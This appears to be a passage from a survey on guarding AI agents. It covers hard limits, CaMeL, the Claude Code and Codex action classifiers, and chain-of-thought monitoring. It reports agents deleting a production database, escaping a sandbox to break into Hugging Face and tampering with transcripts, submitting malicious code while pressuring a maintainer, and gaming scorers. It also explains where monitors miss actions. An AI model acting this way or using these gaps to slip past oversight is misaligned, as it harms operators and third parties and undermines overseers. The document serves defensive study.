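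A second check when the script runs would have better evidence, including the actual list of files about to be deleted. The agent's own envelope can't run this check, because the agent may have finished its work weeks earlier. Whoever controls the other machine has to run it.

### When several sessions each do a part

A harmful task can also be split across several sessions or agents, each doing something ordinary. Ball and colleagues cite work by Glukhov and colleagues (2024) on harmful requests split into harmless-looking questions whose answers someone later combines. The rules with memory described in the previous section don't catch this if each guard's memory covers only its own trace.

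Suppose a company keeps a recovery key in two halves, A and B, and no one is supposed to obtain both. An agent works in two sessions and opens one half in each. A harmless agent opens the same half both times, and a harmful agent opens a different half each time. Either agent is equally likely to start with A or B:

| | Possible pairs, each with probability 50% | D from one session | D from both sessions |
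|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless agent | A then A, or B then B | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful agent | A then B, or B then A | 0 | 1 |

A guard that sees only one session's trace is equally likely to find A or B, whichever agent it is watching. Its error rates must add up to at least 100%, so it does no better than if it ignored the trace and guessed. A guard that sees both traces can avoid mistakes entirely.

To tell the two cases apart, the company therefore needs a shared record that links sessions by user, task, data and recipient. It can then apply ordinary rules with memory to that record. Linking sessions is harder when the work passes through different accounts, and if it passes through different AI providers, the traces may be split among several companies. Larger records also contain more coincidences. Two employees with unrelated, legitimate tasks might open A and B on the same afternoon, so the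 guard must also check whether the results reach the same person.

### When the harm lies in what a person decides

An agent can cause harm by persuading someone else to act, without taking any forbidden action itself. Suppose the office agent writes to Omar, "I recommend renewing the contract with Dana's firm." If the firm made the best offer, this is useful advice. If a competitor offered the same service for half the price and the agent didn't mention it, Omar may waste a lot of the company's money. The envelope has the full message, but the wording is the same in both cases.

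To tell them apart, a guard would need to see the other offers, including any the agent never opened. The trace already contains the offers the agent did open, so the guard can compare those with the recommendation. It would also help to know what Omar knows about the market and whether he will check the advice before signing. His decision is the strongest evidence of the message's effect, but it comes after the message has been sent.

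A reviewer of the business plan in Ball and colleagues' example could apply the proposed criteria to the company's client list and see who would lose service. A rule about "accounts with high support costs" might mainly exclude disabled customers. The reviewer wouldn't need to know why the model chose the rule.

The model's reasoning would be more useful when the advice depends on judgement and the facts allow several answers. The agent may have left out the cheaper offer because it doubted the competitor's reliability, or to help Dana's firm win. Omar could ask about the first reason and assess it for himself. If the second appeared in the agent's chain of thought, a reviewer would have grounds to stop a message that looks ordinary in the trace.

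## How do limits on tools, credentials and networks work, and how have they failed?

A company that can't tell whether an agent's messages leak secrets can run the agent on a machine with no outside connection. Ordinary software enforces this kind of hard limit without understanding the messages. Liu recommends several such limits for institutions that deploy agents, including giving each tool only the permissions it needs, requiring approval at set points and making changes reversible.

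Hard limits have to apply to the tools and the network. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a filter on the agent's final answer can come too late, because the agent may already have changed something by then. The paper proposes an architecture but reports no test results.

A hard limit applies whatever the model intends, but the software that enforces it may have flaws that a capable model might find. Hard limits also block useful work along with harmful work, because they don't distinguish between the two.

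### What each limit stops, and what it costs

An isolated machine, or sandbox, gives the agent its own files and programs and blocks its access to everyone else's. Engineers often use a container, which shares the core of the operating system (the kernel) with other programs on the same computer, so a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which leaves less to attack but uses more memory. If the isolation works, the agent can damage only what is inside, though that could include Lena's only copy of her sales file. Isolation also prevents the agent from fixing a problem on Lena's laptop or using a program that runs only there.

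A closed network stops data from leaving and new instructions from arriving. It also stops the agent from searching the web, installing software it turns out to need, or sending Omar his report. A company that needs some of this access can use a filter that permits connections only to listed addresses. The filter controls where data goes, but not what the recipient does with it. If a listed service forwards requests to other addresses, the agent can reach those indirectly.

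Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that show a service what the holder may do. A narrow, short-lived one might let the office agent read a single folder of sales files for fifteen minutes. If someone steals it, they can't open salaries.csv, and after fifteen minutes they can't open the sales folder either. When an agent passes work to a helper, Sharma and Shah require that the helper get no more authority than the agent has:

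scope(helper) ⊆ scope(agent)

An agent that can't read the salary file therefore can't get at it by delegating the job.

Narrow credentials suit predictable tasks, but an agent told to "investigate the failed deployment" (an example from Sharma and Shah) might have to read files, start programs, open connections and change settings. Nobody can list the exact actions in advance, so the company has to either grant broad access or accept that the agent will keep stopping to ask for more.

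Reversible operations limit how long damage lasts. For example, a service can keep deleted files for 30 days so that they can be restored after a bad deletion. This works only if the agent has no credential that can erase the stored copies. The delay is inconvenient when a company must immediately delete something, such as a customer's personal data.

Spending caps limit losses but don't prevent them. If the office agent can pay suppliers up to £200 a day, it can lose at most £6,000 in 30 days, but it also can't pay a £300 invoice. Ten agents with separate £200 caps could lose £60,000 in that time, so the company may also want a cap on their shared account. Caps can also limit computing time or the number of files an agent can delete in an hour.

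A company can require a person's approval for steps that nobody can undo, such as a large payment. This is a hard limit if the bank won't pay without the approval and the agent can't supply it. But the approver still has to interpret each request, and people who get too many requests tend to stop reading them. Work also halts when the approver is unavailable.

### CaMeL checks where data came from

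Most of these limits allow or forbid a whole tool, file or address, but a message to the same person may be fine with one attachment and leak data with another. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every tool call. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

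Suppose Lena asks the office agent to send Omar the document he requested on Monday, and the name of the document is in the meeting notes. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the notes also decides what to do next, so a planted line could redirect it. CaMeL divides the work:

1. A planning model reads Lena's request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the document's name, open the document, send it to Omar.
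2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the document's name, a second model reads the notes and returns the name. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the company's rules.

A planted line can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program already exists when the second model reads the notes. It could still make that model return "salaries.csv". The interpreter would then refuse to send the file, because Omar isn't among the people allowed to read it. If he were, he would get the wrong attachment, but one he was already allowed to read.

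The labels also carry over to anything computed from the data. If the program computes z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Lena and Omar may read the sales file, and Lena and Priya may read the bonus file. CaMeL then lets only Lena read a summary that draws on both, even if the summary doesn't reveal anyone's bonus. CaMeL therefore still blocks some harmless messages, but unlike the two-state automaton, it doesn't block every later message to an outsider once a confidential file is read.

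AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks, such as office work and banking, that includes planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the CaMeL paper reported 67%. CaMeL used a little under three times as many tokens as the undefended system.

CaMeL's design doesn't fit some requests. If Lena writes "do whatever Omar's email asks", the right plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. CaMeL also can't stop a planted line from making a summary false, and somebody has to write the rules and keep the lists of readers up to date.

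CaMeL defends against instructions planted by attackers, but it assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. A misaligned planning model could write a harmful program, although the interpreter would still check each tool call and the company could read the whole program before running it. An envelope around an ordinary agent receives only one proposed action at a time.

Two later designs apply the idea to agents that need more flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes FIDES, which lets the model choose each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. FIDES can store untrusted results in variables so that the model doesn't read them. If the model does read them, their labels restrict what it can do afterwards.

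*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the fixed plan to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write out every branch before it sees anything. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and an attacker who controlled part of the screen could still influence which branch they took.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

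In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to a public account by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. When a credential didn't work, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token from a file unrelated to the job, and the deletion took nine seconds.

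Several limits were missing. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its user to delete data. Railway deleted the data immediately, without asking for confirmation. It kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the remedies don't depend on the reason. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay to the kind of deletion request the agent had used.

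Hard limits could have prevented this loss. The request would have failed if the token could only edit web addresses. A delay would have given Crane time to cancel the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have let him restore the data himself. Judging the request correctly would have been harder for a guard, because deleting a staging volume can be sensible. The guard would have needed information showing that this volume held production data.

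### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

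The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, and many of them shared one credential for it. The network filter worked as intended when agents tried to connect directly to the internet. But the package service could reach the internet, and it had flaws. It also didn't separate its users, so agents that were meant to work alone could leave notes for one another.

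Once outside, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Short-lived credentials might have expired before the agents found them. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. A guard that monitored one agent's trace would have had only a tiny part of the evidence.

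Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate answers the scorer would accept. But they believed it would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained the answer properly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. The attack grew out of a false belief about the scoring, so a guard could hardly have predicted it from the assigned tasks.

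OpenAI's staff had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service to communicate. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the package service offline, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and blocked the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

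Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not realise that its own models might be responsible until 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files while following up a separate alert.

METR found that agents had successfully tampered with some transcripts, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

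OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, without even indirect internet access. The company also now expects staff to pause any activity that sets off one of its most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI could probably have prevented the escape with a stricter limit, by putting a fixed copy of the packages inside each sandbox with no shared service behind it. The agents would then have had no service to send requests through, but they also couldn't have installed anything missing from the copy. In June, staff had the evidence but misinterpreted it and judged that the test could continue, whereas under the 30-minute rule, doubt is now a reason to stop.

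OpenAI also reports that its production harness and instructions can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. But tests of dangerous capabilities often deliberately omit such safeguards, so preventing attacks during those tests depends mostly on the hard limits.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

In the UK AISI incident involving Mythos 5, which happened the same month, the agents could reach the internet without escaping. The institute had deliberately left access open so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models had to solve security challenges on simulated networks.

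In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

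This activity started on 25 July. Three days later, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it acknowledges that it did not reconsider its open-internet policy quickly enough as models improved.

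Open access also made the runs less separate. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The sandboxes did keep the agents out of UK AISI's other systems.

Programmers submit code to strangers' projects every day, so to stop the worst of this, a guard would have had to recognise that this particular code was malicious. The agent's own account of what it was doing might not have helped. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

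If the agents had been able to reach only a local store of approved tools, the maintainer would have been safe regardless of the model's reasoning. The test would have been less realistic, though, because a real attacker can use the whole internet.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and better-designed tests, including checks that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that these changes were in place and that most testing could resume. Staff must now justify any internet access they give agents. Later that month, UK AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

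### Limits that nobody had checked, and one that held

Instructions can also state a limit that the software doesn't enforce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

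Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts from tests that had also been online. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found these transcripts and discovered a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

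The missing limit was simple, and testing it would have been much easier than searching millions of transcripts. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a limit that held. A configuration mistake had made a task impossible, and the model kept looking for ways to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert, did no damage and leaked nothing, but the institute believes it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

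## How well does a guard judge actions when it sees only requests and actions?

An agent that tidies a software project needs permission to delete files, which also lets it delete the wrong ones. Hard limits don't determine which deletions are right, so somebody has to judge each one. Claude Code used to leave this to the user, who had to approve most commands and file changes before they happened.

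People soon stop reading permission requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they read those more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

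In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model called an action classifier allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

### Three tiers and two stages

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do commands that the user has specifically approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad approvals, such as one covering every Python program.
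2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect and undo the changes.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the output is "block", the classifier gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. The first stage is fast and uses little compute, and the second allows many harmless actions that the first would have blocked.

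The original version had more than twenty block rules, written in ordinary language. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The instructions told the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, however it was worded. For example, if the agent wrote a script and then ran it, the classifier was supposed to assess the script.

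Anthropic has since divided the rules into hard and soft ones. No user request can override the built-in hard rule, which forbids leaking data. A user can override a soft rule by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

Users can also add limits in conversation, such as "don't push". According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so it may stop applying a limit if the harness shortens a long conversation and removes the message that stated it. A rule in the settings file avoids this problem because ordinary software enforces it.

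### Why the classifier can't read the agent's reasoning

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, now, the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, the agent's messages to the user, or the results of tool calls. This guard therefore has less information than an envelope with the full trace, which would include those results.

Anthropic removed the agent's own text from the classifier's input so that the agent couldn't influence the decision with its own arguments. For example, an agent about to delete a branch (a separate line of work on the code) might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and a classifier that read the claim might allow the deletion.

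Tool results pose a different risk because they can contain prompt injections. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, and the agent proposes to do so. The classifier hasn't read the page, so the page can't influence its decision. The classifier can block the action because the user never asked for it. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to suspicious ones.

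Because it sees only requests and actions, the classifier often can't determine where a value came from. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs, chosen the closest match from someone else's jobs, or invented it. The tool call is the same in each case. The classifier also couldn't apply the rule about known payees that Kekatos and colleagues tested, because that rule depends on which accounts a lookup returned.

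Anthropic compared versions of its classifier that saw different amounts of context. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's explanation is that a longer record is harder to read and leaves more room for the agent's framing. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic chose to show the classifier user messages and tool calls. It gives no figures for these differences.

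Later versions supply some of the missing facts without relying on the agent to report them. Before a command that would discard any unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination is public when the agent tries to publish code, because a command that is routine for a private destination can leak code if the destination is public.

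### Sub-agents and refusals

When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anything the main agent asked for would look authorised to a classifier that saw only the sub-agent's session. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the sub-agent starts, while the record still shows that the idea came from an agent. It then checks each of the sub-agent's actions as usual. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case something the sub-agent read had redirected it. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, but with a warning.

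When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The task can usually continue, so a mistaken block often just means the agent has to try again. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Unattended runs have no user to ask. In the March version, Anthropic ended these runs when they reached either threshold. Under the current rules, Claude Code still refuses the blocked action but lets the agent continue. A few mistaken blocks therefore no longer end a long task, but a persistent agent gets more chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

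### The results from March 2026

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
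|---|---|---|
| Real calls: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions: dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial leaks: dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real calls, the second stage reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40. An agent that made 500 similar calls would be wrongly blocked about twice. But the second stage also makes the classifier miss two to three times as many dangerous actions.

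The 17% figure is the most relevant one for everyday use, but it amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases weren't a random sample, because they include only actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions when tuning the first stage, so the miss rate could be higher on new cases. The test is good evidence that the classifier misses a substantial minority of such actions, but it can't establish whether the true rate is 12% or 25%, or that a later version with a 13% miss rate is better.

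In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook the user's consent to something related for consent to the action itself. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) but hadn't mentioned a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

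The user's words can clear most blocks, so it matters a great deal whether the user really wrote them. *Ajar* (2026), a test of defences for agents, instructed Claude to propose specific tool calls. When the instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This may not be an error, because users are entitled to ask for many risky things. But anyone who can insert text where the user's message belongs may gain much of the user's authority.

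### Four chances to miss

A miss rate of 17% applies to one dangerous action, and a long task may involve several. If the agent attempts four and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.53

or about 53%. The uncertainty in the 17% carries over. With a miss rate of 9% the answer would be 31%, and with 30% it would be 76%. In an unattended run that continued after every refusal, ten independent attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one miss.

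The misses probably aren't independent. If the classifier misreads "clean up the PR", it may misread it the same way each time, so it may allow all four actions or none. In the extreme case, all four pass 17% of the time and none pass otherwise. The risk also depends on how many actions the harm requires. One wrong deletion can be enough to lose a database. If an agent could do damage only by completing four dangerous steps, independent misses would let all four through less than 0.1% of the time.

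### Do people do better?

People did much worse than the classifier in a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic paid for the study, and a research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their decisions. The testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

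The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The classifier missed 116 in all, so 110 got past both. Adding a tired reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have achieved very little, because these testers would have caught only about 5% of its misses if they had reviewed everything it allowed. They did better on the commands it blocked, refusing about 15% of those.

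The study is strong evidence of approval fatigue, but the testers had none of their own code at risk, and people protecting a real database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the hardest cases in March depended on what the user had agreed to. Anthropic recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

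Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

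This comparison involves real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would differ between two equally safe modes if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one than in the other.

### What outside testers found

During a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, while Apollo kept others back for a second test. Across both groups, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

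Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. Its testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so nearly all the resistance came from the models. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the classifier would protect a model that had been fooled. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Rehberger later got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

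In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich found much higher miss rates on a deliberately difficult test. They gave Claude Code 128 requests whose scope was easy to misjudge, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when other people had jobs with similar names. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised ones.

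Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project's list of stored files instead. Auto mode allowed these edits without review because they fell in the second tier, which includes ordinary edits inside the project folder.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review:

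| Actions the classifier reviewed | Blocked | Allowed | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 27 | 64 | 30% |
| Authorised | 22 | 47 | 32% |

The classifier blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones. The rates at which it blocked authorised actions and allowed unauthorised ones add up to 102%, while a guard that blocked at random would average 100%. Some agents retried blocked commands one by one, which inflated the number of mistaken blocks, but the classifier did not distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones on these requests.

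Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier was reacting to the scale of an action. It tended to stop commands that affected many things, but rarely stopped those that precisely targeted the wrong thing. Recognising a wrong target requires information about who owns each job or branch. The agent usually gets that information from tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the boundary of what the user had authorised and tested the version available in April with a single model. The two figures show that a guard's miss rate depends strongly on the cases it has to judge.

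### When the same command has different effects

Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. One attack he describes disguises installing a malicious software package as a routine step in running a project's tests. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against this, because the command that fetches the package would look ordinary.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related problem using 102 dangerous tasks. In each task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. If the agent runs the tool without first inspecting it, a guard that reads only requests and actions sees the same evidence in both cases.

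Researchers at Singapore Management University ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent. The harm went ahead in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Because they used these models, their figures are better evidence about the design than about the version Anthropic's customers use.

They then replaced the classifier with their own guard, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection. A separate model receives a short report of what happened, including changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read. Caper keeps the changes if the model allows the command and otherwise restores the container to its earlier state. With the agent and the deciding model unchanged, harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the safe twins.

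Making a text-based guard stricter didn't achieve this. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's model the full conversation but no report of effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the guard blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm further, but the guard still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Once the model had the observed effects, the guard blocked 1% of them.

Caper can judge only what happens in its trial run. A tool could recognise the container and behave well there, or wait until later to do its damage. The tests included no attacker who tried either. Actions that take effect outside the container, such as sending a message or making a payment, can't be tried and then undone.

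### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain folders and run commands but has no internet access. It needs approval to do anything outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent answers these approval requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
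| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, tool calls, project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What it doesn't read | Reasoning, the agent's messages, tool results | Hidden reasoning |
| After repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, asks the user; an unattended run continues | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, ends the agent's turn |

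OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. But it reads the agent's account of its work and material that an attacker may have written, and Anthropic removed both from what its guard sees. During testing, OpenAI found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer instead approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

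These figures measure convenience. They don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous or how many of the 7 refused ones were harmless, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%. To test safety, OpenAI's staff used mostly artificial cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of planted instructions that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI attributes most of those extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block.

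The 9.7% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% are not directly comparable, because the first comes from artificial cases and the second from 52 real ones. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs that ran both products on the same attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and about 6% with Auto-review. Auto-review made a much larger difference in this test than auto mode, which had almost no successful attacks left to stop. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version may score differently.

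Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend additional kinds of monitoring for that risk, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

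## What does access to the reasoning add, and can it be kept?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests how much reading an agent's chain of thought helps a monitor, using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In the full account, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent. An agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French.

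### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a hint points to one of them. The model picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the matching answers. Nobody can tell which answers the hint caused, so a monitor gets a full score for detection if it flags at least 71% of the matching answers. More realistic versions add a patient's own guess to a medical case, or put the user's gender in the model's stored memories.

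A process test uses a problem that has only a few known methods of solution. In one, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime of two millionths of a second. Experts listed three ways to solve it. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which from the evidence. These tests measure detection but not false alarms, because a model that gets the answer wrong may have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

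In an outcome-property test, the result shows what the agent did. In one such test, OpenAI gives an agent a programming task with an impossible speed requirement. If the code passes anyway, the agent must have tampered with the test. In another test, the agent gets a copy of OpenAI's own code and is told to sabotage it, but the monitor doesn't see that instruction. This kind of test is the most relevant to a guard because it concerns harmful actions. But the labels can be wrong, because an honest solution counts as cheating if the task turns out to be possible.

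### Scoring a monitor

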